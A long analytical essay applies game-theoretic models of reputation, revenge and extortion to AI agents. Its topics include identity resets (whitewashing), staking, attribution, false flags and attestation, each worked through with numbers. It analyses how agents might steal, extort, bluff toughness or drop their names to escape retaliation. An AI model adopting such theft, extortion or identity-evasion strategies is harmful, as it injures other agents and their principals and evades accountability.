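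The proof limits how many times revenge can surprise a thief. Suppose that the herder always learns who robbed him, and that a thief gains 10 from a theft and loses 20 if the herder takes revenge. A thief then attacks only if he thinks the chance of revenge is at most one half, so b is 0.5. Since a committed avenger is certain to take revenge, each time the herder does so, the probability that he is a committed avenger at least doubles. If that probability starts at 1 percent (q = 0.01), it reaches at least 64 percent after six such surprises. From then on thieves think revenge more likely than not, and they stay away. In general the number of surprises cannot exceed ln q / ln b, which here is 6.6.

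The herder loses 25 on each theft he avenges, counting both the animal and the revenge. If all six thefts come at the start, avenging them is better than losing an animal every season forever only if his d is at least about 0.92. The threshold was 0.6 when a single act of revenge was enough to establish his reputation. A very patient herder, with a d of 0.99, gains a lot because his average loss falls from 10 a season to about 1.5.

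The herder must also survive long enough to benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games that a player's action can end for good, as when speculators attack a currency and bring down the central bank. Such a game may well end before the long-lived player has surprised his opponents often enough to build a reputation. If each raid had a one-in-five chance of ruining the herder, he could expect only about five raids, but he might need six. An AI agent that a single successful attack can disable faces the same problem.

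Levine and Fudenberg add a qualification for games in which the players move in turn. A customer who doesn't buy never finds out whether the seller would have delivered good work, so an honest seller with no reputation may never get the chance to earn one. This is a problem for conduct reputation, but it hardly affects deterrence. A thief who stays away also learns nothing about the herder, but the herder wanted him to stay away. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) found that concern for reputation can do harm if partners are free to stay away and might misread any action that would attract them as a sign of bad character. This is a risk for an agent that both trades and retaliates, since onlookers who mistake its retaliation for aggression may trade with others instead.

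### Predators who also plan ahead

Each challenger so far has cared only about its own encounter. A predator that expects to meet the same victim many times has more reasons to attack. It may accept a loss today to find out whether the victim is really committed to revenge, or it may expect repeated attacks to eventually succeed.

Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, proved that a reputation can still protect a defender against such an opponent if the game is one of conflicting interests. In these games, the strategy the defender would most like to commit to leaves the opponent with no more than he could secure if the defender did whatever hurt him most. Theft fits this definition because a herder who always retaliates leaves the thief with 0, which the thief can always get by staying at home.

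An earlier version of the article, Schmidt (1992), explains the reasoning in more detail. A thief who attacks despite a high chance of retaliation expects to lose from that attack, so he attacks only if he expects to make up the loss later. Because later gains count for less, they must come fairly soon. He must therefore think there is a real chance that the herder will give in at some encounter in the near future. If the herder retaliates then too, he surprises the thief, which, as before, he can do only a limited number of times. A more patient thief can wait longer for his compensation and will accept a smaller chance of it, so the herder may have to endure more attacks.

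The limit rises steeply with the thief's patience. If the thief is otherwise the same and still has a 1 percent suspicion, the tightest limit from Schmidt's proof is about 190 attacks when the thief's d is 0.5 and about 50,000 when it is 0.9. The real number could be far lower, because the proof must hold whatever else the thief might suspect. A guarantee that starts after 50,000 thefts is useless to a herder, but it might be of some use to a program that deals with others thousands of times a day, if the program could survive the losses. The theorem also helps only if the defender is much more patient than the thief. Schmidt reports that in some games of conflicting interests, a defender without this advantage does markedly worse.

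*Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer, 2005) identifies a narrower class of games in which reputation works between equally patient players. In these games, the opponent's best reply to the commitment strategy gives the defender his highest possible payoff and the opponent the lowest payoff he can be held to. The chain-store game is one of them. If one more act of revenge would convince the thief and bring the herder lasting peace, an ordinary herder will consider giving in only if that too leads to nearly unbroken peace. Such peace leaves the thief with next to nothing, so he cannot later make up what he loses to revenge today. He therefore attacks only if there is a fair chance that the herder will give in today, which makes each act of revenge a real surprise. The number of attacks has a limit that does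 not grow as the two become more patient.

This works only if the thief thinks it unlikely that the herder is some third kind of person, such as one who eventually pays persistent thieves to go away. The result also applies only to pure predators. If the thief could also be a trading partner, the herder probably does best by trading with him, and the thief gains from trade too, so their interests no longer strictly conflict. This limits how far the theorem applies to AI agents, which usually meet to do business.

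Between equally patient players, a reputation can be worthless even when both would benefit from it. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, describes an example by Cripps and Thomas. Two players each get 1 if the first plays Top and the second plays Left, and otherwise both get 0. The second player thinks the first may be committed to Top. In one equilibrium, she still plays Right for so long that both end up with almost nothing. The first player occasionally chooses Bottom, and if she played Left in one of those rare rounds, both would get 0 forever after. If she is patient, even a tiny chance of this outweighs the 1 she could get today. Because Bottom is so rare, she learns almost nothing from seeing Top again, so the first player's reputation grows too slowly to help him.

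Chan showed in 2000 that failures like this are common. When the players are equally patient and move at the same time, almost any outcome is possible unless the game has strictly conflicting interests or the commitment action is the first player's best move whatever the other does. Costly retaliation never meets the second condition, because it brings an immediate loss.

These failures are somewhat fragile, however. Pei notes that the example no longer holds if the first player might be committed to a strategy that randomizes between the two actions. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, show that it also no longer holds if the first player sees the second player's move before choosing his own. Once he has seen Left, punishing her would mean giving up a certain payoff of 1 and his reputation, so she has no reason to fear punishment. Most retaliation happens in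 this order, because the victim is responding to an attack.

*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* finds that facing several long-lived opponents can also severely restrict a patient player's ability to build a reputation, even though he could have exploited the same small doubt against any one of them alone.

### When the predator is stubborn too

A predator can also build a reputation, either for attacking whatever happens or for hitting back at victims who resist. Extortion depends on this kind of reputation. In Schmidt's version of the chain-store game, the entrant would most like to commit to entering every time, which would leave the chain with no more than the minimum it could secure anyway. The chain's preferred commitment would likewise hold the entrant to his minimum. They can't both succeed, and Schmidt finds that the advantage goes to the player who is sufficiently more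 patient or sufficiently more likely to be a commitment type.

Kreps and Wilson study this contest in the second half of their article and compare it to the game of chicken. An ordinary thief keeps attacking and an ordinary herder keeps retaliating, each hoping the other will give in. The longer both hold out, the more each suspects that the other will never stop. Each would eventually give in to an opponent who was committed to fighting on, and one of them may give in before the fighting starts.

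Whether the herder or the thief is likely to give in first depends on how much each loses in a round of fighting compared with what he gains by winning. Suppose that each thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other is committed, and that they meet very often until some known date. The herder loses 15 in each round by retaliating, and winning would save him 10 a round. The thief suffers a net loss of 10 in each round the herder retaliates, and winning would bring him 10 a round. With these numbers, Kreps and Wilson's formulas imply that the herder gives in at once with probability of about 78 percent. If the herder lost only 5 by retaliating, the thief would give in at once with probability 90 percent. When only the herder might be committed, a large loss from retaliating did not prevent deterrence over a long series of rounds, but it puts him at a serious disadvantage when the thief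 might be committed too.

A predator who attacks only once has little reason to bluff in this way, because he won't be there to benefit. Kreps and Wilson make this point about challengers who each play a single round, so extortion is mainly a danger from predators who come back. Atakan and Ekmekci later proved that when two equally patient players may both be committed, play comes to resemble a war of attrition, in which each takes losses until one gives in. The danger is fairly concrete for AI agents, because a programmer who can build an agent that always retaliates can just as easily build one that never stops attacking.

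In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analyzed a related contest between two bargainers, each of whom may be an obstinate type who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. If both can make offers frequently, the outcome does not depend on the rules about who makes an offer when. Delay wastes part of what they are dividing, but the delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. In that limit, if many kinds of obstinacy are possible, each side's share is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. If one side loses 1 percent by waiting a day and the other loses 4 percent, the more patient side gets four fifths.

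Extortion is also a bargain over how much the victim pays for peace, so a patient extortionist should be able to demand more from a victim it knows is in a hurry. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a bargainer who does not know which of two discount rates her opponent has. If the model's obstinate types never change their demands, she can expect almost exactly what she would get against an opponent known to be the more patient type. An AI agent with a deadline therefore has good reason to keep it secret.

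### Who can deter whom

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a challenger suffers his loss in the same encounter as his attack. He feels it even if he cares nothing about the future, and he has no interest in testing the defender for the sake of later gains. Impatient predators are for that reason the easiest to deter, as long as retaliation is quick. If it comes t periods after the attack, the predator's condition becomes

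g < p × r × L × dᵗ,

where d is the predator's own discount factor. With the original numbers and certain revenge, the thief's expected loss is 20 and his gain is 10. Revenge in the same season deters a thief whose d is 0.5. Revenge one season later counts as only 10 to him, which no longer exceeds the gain. A thief with a d of 0.9 holds back even if revenge takes six seasons.

A predator that will no longer exist when retaliation arrives gives it no weight, however large L is and however patient the predator is. Unless the loss falls on its principal, an AI agent that shuts down after its task is in this position, and so, in effect, is one that has dropped its name. An agent with an hour left to run may still be quite sensitive to retaliation that takes a minute. Experiments are needed to show how language models respond to different time horizons.

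The table assumes that everyone can see who attacked whom and how the victim responded.

| Defender | One-off predator that retaliation can still reach | Predator on a finite task | Patient predator | Predator gone before retaliation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes, though the defender may first have to retaliate several times | Yes, if retaliation comes before the task ends; if the defender faces no other predators, the threat fades in the last few encounters | Sometimes: if the defender is much more patient, or if the two are equally patient, have nothing to gain from trade, and only the defender might be committed | No, unless the loss falls on someone who remains, such as the principal |
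| Impatient, or near the end of its own task | Only if the predator already thinks that the chance of a committed avenger is greater than b | The same, and only if retaliation comes before the task ends | Rarely; the predator can afford to test the defender, and extortion is a danger | No, with the same exception |

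## When an agent can drop its name or be copied

An AI agent with a bad record may be able to drop its name and register under a new one, which is called an identity reset, or whitewashing. A cattle thief had to leave his clan and herds to escape his reputation. Identity resets weaken deterrence because retaliation against an abandoned name hurts nobody. Victims face a related problem when a principal stops and restarts an agent or runs many copies of it at once. This re-instantiation can erase the record that made the agent feared or spread it across the whole group.

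### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) ask how much cooperation survives when anyone can shed a bad reputation online for free. They cite a woman whom an online support group for eating disorders exposed as a fraud. She moved on to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when its members also threw her out, she joined another group.

In their model, a large population meets in random pairs, and everyone can see the full record of every name. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat each other get 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim gets −1. After each round a fixed share of the players leaves and new ones take their place. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, this stops working, because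 a cheat comes back as a newcomer and players cooperate with newcomers.

Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating for good after a single act of cheating anywhere. Nobody would then gain by cheating under any name, but one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation for the whole population. A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who cheat all newcomers, including honest ones, just often enough to make starting again under a new name unattractive.

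Each player loses roughly half a unit this way over a lifetime. If one player in ten leaves every round, average payoffs are about 95 percent of what full cooperation would bring. They fall to about 89 percent if one in five leaves, so dues weigh more heavily on short-lived agents. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does appreciably better. Established players must be better off than newcomers by enough that nobody wants to cheat and return under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established players take from newcomers, because they gain half of what the newcomers lose.

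A fee for each new name would avoid the mistreatment, but a fee high enough to stop rich players from cheating repeatedly may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person only one name for each setting. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue names per principal, not per agent, because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct entities. Reid and colleagues recommend binding every agent's identity to a verified principal so that others can see when many names belong to one party.

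Dues of this kind require a public record. Without one, new partners can start small instead. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives an example in which each partner earns 8 a round from full cooperation, or 17 from cheating a partner who fully trusts it. The partners earn 1 each in the first round and 2 each in the second, then cooperate fully from the third. An agent that repeatedly cheats in the third round and moves to a new partner averages about 6.7 a round, less than the 8 it would earn by staying. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) gives the general condition for very patient players, which is that a player's total sacrifice so far with its current partner must exceed its gain from cheating once. In this example, the player has sacrificed 7 and then 6, for a total of 13,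 and would gain 9 by cheating.

Both arrangements punish a cheat by making it wait for other people's cooperation, which is no threat to a thief that never trades.

### What a new name has to cost

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang (2005) calculated how large the penalty for taking a new name must be to protect tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates with strangers, then copies its partner's last move, a mild form of retaliation. In their main example, each player scores 3 when both cooperate, and a player who cheats a cooperator scores 5. A whitewasher cheats in every round and then changes its name, so tit-for-tat players always treat it as a stranger and cooperate. It scores 5 a round against them, while they score 3 with one another, so whitewashers spread through the population.

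Whitewashers, who cheat and then take a new name, stop spreading if a name costs more than the one-time gain from cheating divided by the discount factor d, or about 2.2 in this example when d is 0.9. Trusting strangers only some of the time does not help tit-for-tat players, because whitewashers still do better if there is any trust at all. Players who consult a shared record can resist whitewashers, but in the case Feldman and Chuang analyzed, they must cooperate with fewer than half of all strangers. The exact limit depends on how many players start with good records. Players who trust strangers less also earn less once the whitewashers are gone.

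Some agents may be able to delete single entries from their records while keeping their names, as a restaurant does when it pays a customer to remove a bad review. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied a population whose members can do this and cannot see how many encounters a partner has had. If players live long enough, they almost never cooperate. A player can always delete the latest entry and carry on as before, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects, which cannot improve indefinitely. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, Pei's proof implies that a player cooperates at most 27 times on average, even over thousands of rounds.

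Deletion also makes it harder to prove a commitment. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) examined a firm that may be either committed to good work or an opportunist that can easily erase its failures. Even a small chance that the firm is an opportunist eliminates nearly all of its gain from building a reputation if it expects to operate for a long time. Thieves who see five acts of revenge on a herder's record would have a similar problem, because the herder may have suffered five thefts or fifty. Pei's theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes that the committed action requires a sacrifice in every encounter, and a herder committed to revenge sacrifices nothing when nobody attacks. A herder also has less control over his record than a firm that can buy off reviewers, because the thieves who got away know that they did.

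### Cashing in a good name

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that sells a service under a name worth keeping. Its reputation has a level, which is how well customers rate it, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports the rating. Each runs from 0 to 1. The agent needs both, since a perfect score from two customers brings in little business, and so does a long record of bad work. In the numerical examples, the amount of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so it is 1 when both are 1 and 0.01 for a newcomer that starts at 0.01 on each.

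Each period, the agent either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee of 6 percent of the value the agent handles, minus what it spends on quality. Stealing brings in 70 percent of that value at once, but the agent must then return under a new name, which costs 0.05 and cuts its business to a newcomer's 0.01. An agent at the top therefore gains 0.64 more by stealing than by working honestly in that period.

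The agent's loss from dropping its name depends on its discount factor, d. If reputations change so slowly that they are practically fixed, the agent would have earned 0.06 in each later period under its old name and earns 0.0006 under the new one. Including the direct cost, it loses about 1.18 in total if d is 0.95, so it stays honest, and about 0.58 if d is 0.9, so it steals.

A better reputation gives an agent more to lose, but also more money to steal. For each unit of business, theft yields 0.7 once, and honest work yields 0.06/(1 − d) over the whole future. The two are equal when d is about 0.91. A better reputation makes the agent more reliable if d is higher than that, and makes theft more tempting if d is lower. At a d of 0.9, theft is worth only 0.1 more than honesty per unit of business, which does not cover the fixed cost of starting again until the agent has about 45 percent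 of the maximum business. Such an agent would behave well until its reputation brought in that much business, and then steal. Gatta and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for reputations that change slowly, and found that it begins to break down when they change faster.

They also considered a thief that keeps its name and suffers a lower rating. Theft was generally worthwhile for a wider range of agents in this case than when the thief was forced to restart, because much of the old record survived. Whitewashing is a problem mainly where keeping the bad record would hurt the thief more than starting fresh. The model also assumes that ratings are accurate, which is optimistic for public agent registries, where *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found ratings inflated by parties posting under many names.

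All of this concerns conduct reputation, but the value of the thief's name also matters for retaliation. A victim can threaten a successful trading agent through its name, because the agent would lose a lot of business by dropping it. A newcomer with hardly any business would lose little more from doing so than the direct cost of 0.05.

The temptation to cash in a reputation carries over less well. A herder cashes in a reputation for revenge by letting a theft go unpunished, which saves him 15 no matter how many thieves fear him. However, a feared agent could also rob others who do not dare to retaliate, and it would gain more from this as its reputation grew.

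### Losses a thief can leave behind

Let k be the total loss from dropping a name, including lost business, any dues under the new name and the registration fee. The cattle thief loses L = 40 if the herder takes revenge. If he can escape that whole loss by dropping his name once he is identified, he will lose only the smaller of L and k, so raising L above k does not deter him further. The herder identifies him half the time, so even if revenge is then certain, his expected loss exceeds the gain of 10 only if k is above 20. If k is 5, he expects to lose at most 2.5, so he steals however fierce the herder is. If k is 30, he holds back only if he thinks the chance of revenge once he is identified is more than two in three, compared with one in two if he could not drop his name.

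These figures assume that the thief can wait to learn whether the herder has identified him. If revenge comes without warning, he has to drop his name after every theft to be safe, so any k above 10 deters him. Retaliating quickly therefore makes cheap names less useful. But k can be very low, because a new name needs only a few good ratings to look respectable, and the median fee for posting a rating on the Ethereum blockchain is about five cents, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

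Some losses stay with the principal whatever the agent calls itself. A victim might use up computing credits the principal has paid for, destroy the principal's unfinished work or keep money the principal has already handed over. If the principal bears 25 of the 40, the expected loss is at least 12.5, which deters theft even when a new name costs nothing. If it bears only 15, k has to be above 5 to deter theft. But these losses are hard to inflict, because a careful principal would run a thieving agent on rented hardware with an almost empty account.

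Victims can also retaliate against the thief's whole group, as herders did against clans. Deb (2008), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, proved that this can sustain cooperation even when anyone can give a false name. In the model, members of two communities meet at random, and what a pair does in one meeting determines how they should act in the next. An impostor has not seen the earlier meeting, so may well act wrongly. The victim does not know who the impostor was and punishes everyone in the other community. Similarly, in the early 1130s, Henry I of England allowed London creditors to seize goods from the town or village where a debtor lived.

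However, Deb's communities have fixed members. Collective punishment can restrain a principal only if the principal finds it harder to leave the group than to change names. The customers of one hosting company might be such a group, but a batch of newly registered accounts would not.

### Staking, and who takes the stake

Staking is the most developed proposal for creating losses that a thief can't shed. An agent locks up a deposit before it does business and forfeits some or all of it for misconduct, which is called slashing. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the stake is a share of the value that the agent handles. With the numbers used above and a cost of 3 percent a period for locking up money, a stake of about 61 percent of that value deters even an agent that cares only about today. A stake of about 8 percent is enough for an agent with a d of 0.9, because that agent also cares about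 its name.

Honest agents have to lock up a stake too, and Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake leads them to spend less on quality. If locking up money is expensive, a larger stake can even make theft more tempting to a patient agent with a lot of business, though within the limits of their model it never makes an honest agent steal.

The required stake also becomes very large when detection or punishment is incomplete. In an example from *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an agent economy, an agent must lock up about $376,000 to protect $100,000, because misconduct has an 80.5 percent chance of being detected and the penalty is only 33 percent of the stake. Only agents with cheap capital could take such work, which is a version of Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time or prepaid model use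 instead of money, which principals with more hardware than cash could at least provide.

Somebody must decide when an agent has forfeited its stake. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a disadvantage of deposits compared with entry fees, which need no central authority to judge anyone's conduct. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes an adjudication layer that takes the stake and can permanently bar the owner from deploying agents. That layer is an external enforcer, and where it works well, agents have little need for a reputation for revenge. An automatic contract can replace the judge for breaches that a program can check, such as a missed payment, but it would be hard to use for disputes over the quality of work. Victims could hold the deposits themselves, but a dishonest victim could then keep them.

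### When the victim restarts

Deterrence also fails if the victim forgets the theft. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing in June 2026, which left notes for one another on small public wikis. Each agent ran for about an hour, chose its own username and remembered nothing afterwards. The agents built their usernames from a small common stock of words, with "Open" appearing in 432 of 1,201 names and "Agent" in 295. If somebody had cheated one of these agents, later agents could have known about it only from a note, and an outsider would have had trouble telling which later agents might care.

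An agent that loses its memory but keeps its name can go on deterring thieves for a while, because they judge it by its record. But it cannot retaliate for a theft it has forgotten, and a thief who knows when it restarts will steal from it just before then. An agent that keeps its memory but loses its name can still retaliate, but thieves have no reason to expect it to. It is back in the position of a herder whom thieves think only 1 percent likely to be a committed avenger, and it may have to avenge six thefts before they leave it alone.

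Revenge can be worthwhile even for a herder who sometimes loses his record. The risk of losing it affects his decision in the same way as a lower discount factor. If the chance of losing it in any season is h, revenge is worthwhile when d × (1 − h) is at least 0.6. A herder with a d of 0.9 could therefore lose his record one season in three and still meet this condition. Pei likewise notes that players who sometimes lose their records behave like players who sometimes leave the game.

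A principal can protect an agent's memory by keeping a log outside the agent. On the wikis, pages remained readable long after their authors had gone, typically for about two weeks before a moderator deleted them. An open log is risky, though, because anyone could report a theft that never happened, and an avenger that trusted the log would retaliate against an innocent party. De Marzo and colleagues found that the agents tended to copy whatever was in front of them, which made them easy to steer.

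### Ten copies under one name

Copying can also make a victim much harder to rob. Imagine that a principal runs ten copies of an agent under one name, and each would lose 10 to theft in every period. If thieves regard the copies as one agent, a single act of revenge protects all ten. It still costs 15 but now prevents losses of 100 a period, so it is worthwhile if

15 ≤ 100 × d/(1 − d),

which holds if d is at least about 0.13. A lone agent needs 0.6. A copy whose own task is about to end might therefore still retaliate for the sake of the others, as long as its principal has built it to count their losses. The advantage depends on one act being enough. If thieves rob all ten copies at once and the principal has to answer every theft, revenge costs 150 and the threshold is 0.6 again.

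A shared name should also become known sooner. *The Economics of Collective Brands* explains that buyers can judge a brand better than they can judge any single member, because the brand covers more of the market. Potential thieves would likewise have more chances to hear of an agent with many copies. This partly answers Moritz's objection that a personal reputation deters only thieves who have heard of the person.

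The copies may work for different principals, though, as when many customers rent the same commercial agent. A principal whose copy retaliates then loses the full 15 but receives only a tenth of the benefit. At a d of 0.5, one owner of all ten copies would retaliate, but ten separate owners would not. Free-riding gets worse if thieves judge the group by its average record. If one copy's failure to retaliate leads thieves to attack each copy a tenth of the time, the principal responsible loses only 1 a period, so it will retaliate only if its d is at least about 0.94. An owner of all ten copies would lose 10 a period and would retaliate at a d of 0.6 or more.

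Nocke and Strausz (2022), in *Collective Brand Reputation*, found a similar conflict in companies such as restaurant chains, where quality depends on both headquarters and the local owners. A shared brand helps discipline headquarters, because customers can combine evidence from every branch. But it also tempts each local owner to put in less effort, since the other branches share the damage to the brand's reputation. In an example with four products, one brand is best if the players are very patient, two if moderately patient and four if impatient.

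Nocke and Strausz also show that a common brand outperforms separate ones only if local owners' share of revenue exceeds their share of costs. The developer of a widely rented agent could similarly pay part of the cost of revenge. If it paid 10 of the 15, a principal protecting only its own copy would need a d of about 0.33, as long as thieves did not average the records.

Predators face the same choice about names. If a thief runs ten honest-looking copies under one name, each theft puts the business of all ten at risk, which raises k. The thief therefore has good reason to give each copy its own name.

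Copies can also inherit a reputation for weakness. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations with Applications to the Persistence of Corruption*, showed that new members of an organization may suffer for their elders' misconduct long after those elders have left. If earlier copies of an agent did not retaliate against thefts, thieves will treat the next copy as an easy target even if its principal has since programmed it to retaliate. That principal might do better to drop the agent's name and start again with no reputation.

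## When agents cannot prove who they are or who attacked them

A reputation for retaliation protects an agent only if predators can recognize the agent before they attack, and if the agent can work out who attacked it afterward, a task known as attribution. The reputation is also worth little if weak agents can pose as tough ones. Software offers good tools for recognizing agents and exposing impostors, but it helps much less with attribution because an attacker has no reason to identify itself.

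### Finding the attacker

If the herder can identify the thief only one time in five (p = 0.2), even certain retaliation won't deter theft, because the thief expects to lose at most 8 and the animal is worth 10. The herder would have to inflict a loss of more than 50 or identify thieves more often.

A victim may also blame the wrong agent. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with cyberattacks in mind. One defender faces several possible attackers, and at most one of them has a chance to attack at a time. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of the servers or the style of the malicious code, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each attacker is to be guilty.

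The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each. The Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm in 2018, when it reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database that was a test by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party. Iran failed to detect an attack when the Stuxnet worm was damaging its centrifuges, and attributed the damage to faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage. The US Department of Defense misidentified its attackers in 1998, when it blamed Iraq for attacks on its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

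False alarms weaken deterrence because a man who may suffer revenge anyway has less to lose by stealing. Let f be the chance that the herder blames him when nobody has stolen anything, perhaps because a cow has strayed. He then holds back only if

g < (p − f) × r × L.

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the chance of revenge (r) has to be above 0.83 to deter an attacker, compared with 0.5 if there are no false alarms. If f is 0.25 or more, even certain revenge does not deter the attacker.

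Hitting an innocent party is also costly for the avenger. Suppose the herder's discount factor is 0.75, so that a future without theft is worth 30 to him. Revenge costs 15, which leaves a net gain of 15. If attacking the wrong family would start a feud that costs him another 45, he should retaliate only if he is at least two-thirds sure of the culprit. (This assumes that his revenge impresses other thieves whether or not he hits the right family.)

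Because of this caution, one thief's behavior affects how much the others can steal. Suppose an eastern and a western family both steal from a herder. When either steals, the trail leads toward its own land four times in five and toward the other family's land one time in five. If both steal equally often, a trail leading west points to the western family with 80 percent probability, and the herder retaliates. If the eastern family starts to steal three times as often, that probability falls to 57 percent. The herder then does nothing, so the western family can steal more too. Baliga and colleagues prove more generally that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they usually attack more. These increases don't continue without limit, because suspicion depends on how often each attacks relative to the rest, and the model always has exactly one equilibrium.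 But a single reckless agent in an open environment could make all the others harder to deter.

An attacker can also plant misleading evidence, known as a false flag. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate the others, it preferred to imitate those who were more aggressive or easier to copy. It also preferred those who were easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to them is more convincing. With a false flag, a thief can even benefit from an avenger, because the thief gets the stolen goods while a competitor suffers the revenge.

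### When better evidence backfires

In the model, better detection helps if the defender catches more attacks whose source is clear, has fewer false alarms, or catches more attacks of every kind without becoming worse at telling attackers apart. But Baliga and colleagues found two ways better detection can backfire.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In an invented example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who is guilty. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at four out of five opportunities and Saudi Arabia at one out of two. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but they look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough about either country,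 so it stops retaliating, and both attack at every opportunity.

Looking for proof can also weaken deterrence when the existing evidence is already strong enough to act on. A second example has only one possible attacker. Suspicious traffic appears in three quarters of attacks and in one quarter of periods without an attack. The attacker takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack, and the defender retaliates against two thirds of suspicious traffic. Then the defender discovers a snippet of code that appears in a quarter of attacks and never otherwise. Suspicious traffic without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the defender retaliates against only a third of it, and the attacker takes a third of its opportunities.

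In both examples the defender decides whether to retaliate after seeing the evidence. An AI agent's designer can choose a rule in advance, and Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to the best rule never faces more attacks and often faces fewer. The best rule may be selective, so an agent that retaliates at every suspicion would be badly designed. In one of their cases, an uncommitted defender retaliates half the time after both moderate and strong evidence. A committed defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, because attacks are rarer and a larger share of the moderate evidence is false.

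### Recognizing a dangerous target

Moritz's objection concerns raiders who do not know whose cattle they are taking. A raider who does not recognize an owner known for taking revenge will act just like one whom nothing deters, and if there are enough such raiders, revenge is not worthwhile, however patient the owner is. An AI agent that works through a rented server or somebody else's account could easily go unrecognized in the same way.

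Digital signatures largely solve the problem of proving identity, if thieves check them. An agent signs its messages with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can verify that a message came from the holder of the secret key, and nobody else can forge the signature. The public key can serve as the agent's name, so no central authority is needed. A thief can then confirm that the agent it is about to rob holds the same key as the one that struck back last month.

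The key identifies its holder but doesn't show how the holder will behave. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that a language-model agent has several parts, including a model, instructions, tools and memory, and that changing any of them can change what the agent does. A principal might install a model less willing to retaliate and keep the old key. Signatures also do little to identify attackers. A victim can help protect itself from cheats by refusing to trade with anyone who doesn't sign, but an intruder doesn't need the victim's consent and so can attack without signing.

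### When weak agents bluff

A weak agent may copy whatever sign tough agents use. Economists' usual answer is costly signaling, a display that leaves a tough agent better off but a weak one worse off. Suppose again that being left alone is worth 30. If a tough herder loses 12 by picking a public fight and a weak one loses 35, only the tough pick fights, and thieves can rely on the sign. If a weak herder loses only 20, he gains by copying it.

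Some bluffing does not weaken deterrence. Suppose 30 herders in 100 are tough, and thieves hold back if they think a herder showing a sign of toughness is more likely than not to be tough. The sign deters thieves as long as fewer than 30 of the 70 weak herders copy it. Beyond that, thieves rob everyone who displays it, including the tough herders. Poor attribution leaves less room for bluffing. If the chance of identifying the thief (p) falls from 0.5 to 0.4, thieves hold back only if the chance that the herder is tough (r) is above 0.625, and the sign fails once 18 weak herders copy it.

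Most signs that an AI agent would retaliate are too easy to fake. Any agent can put a threat in its profile. A record of past revenge is better evidence, but a principal could run both the thief and the avenger and stage the fight, losing almost nothing. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that a reputation score cannot be both informative and safe from invented identities if it treats all names alike. A thief could rely only on reports from agents it already knows, but it would then hear of fewer avengers. A demonstration that an agent can do real harm is harder to fake, though it may also teach others how to defend themselves. Agents can also pretend to trace attackers better than they can.

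### Showing the code

An agent may not need a history of revenge if it can prove what program it is running. In remote attestation, a secure chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A thief could compare the fingerprint with published code and see that the program always retaliates. The thief's estimate of r would then be 1 even if the agent had never taken revenge, and a weak agent could not bluff.

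The thief would have to trust the manufacturer, and the fingerprint would have to cover everything that affects the agent's behavior. Even a complete fingerprint does not reveal what a large language model will do in a new situation. The principal would also have to be unable to stop the program after a theft, when the stolen goods are gone and revenge would cost 15.

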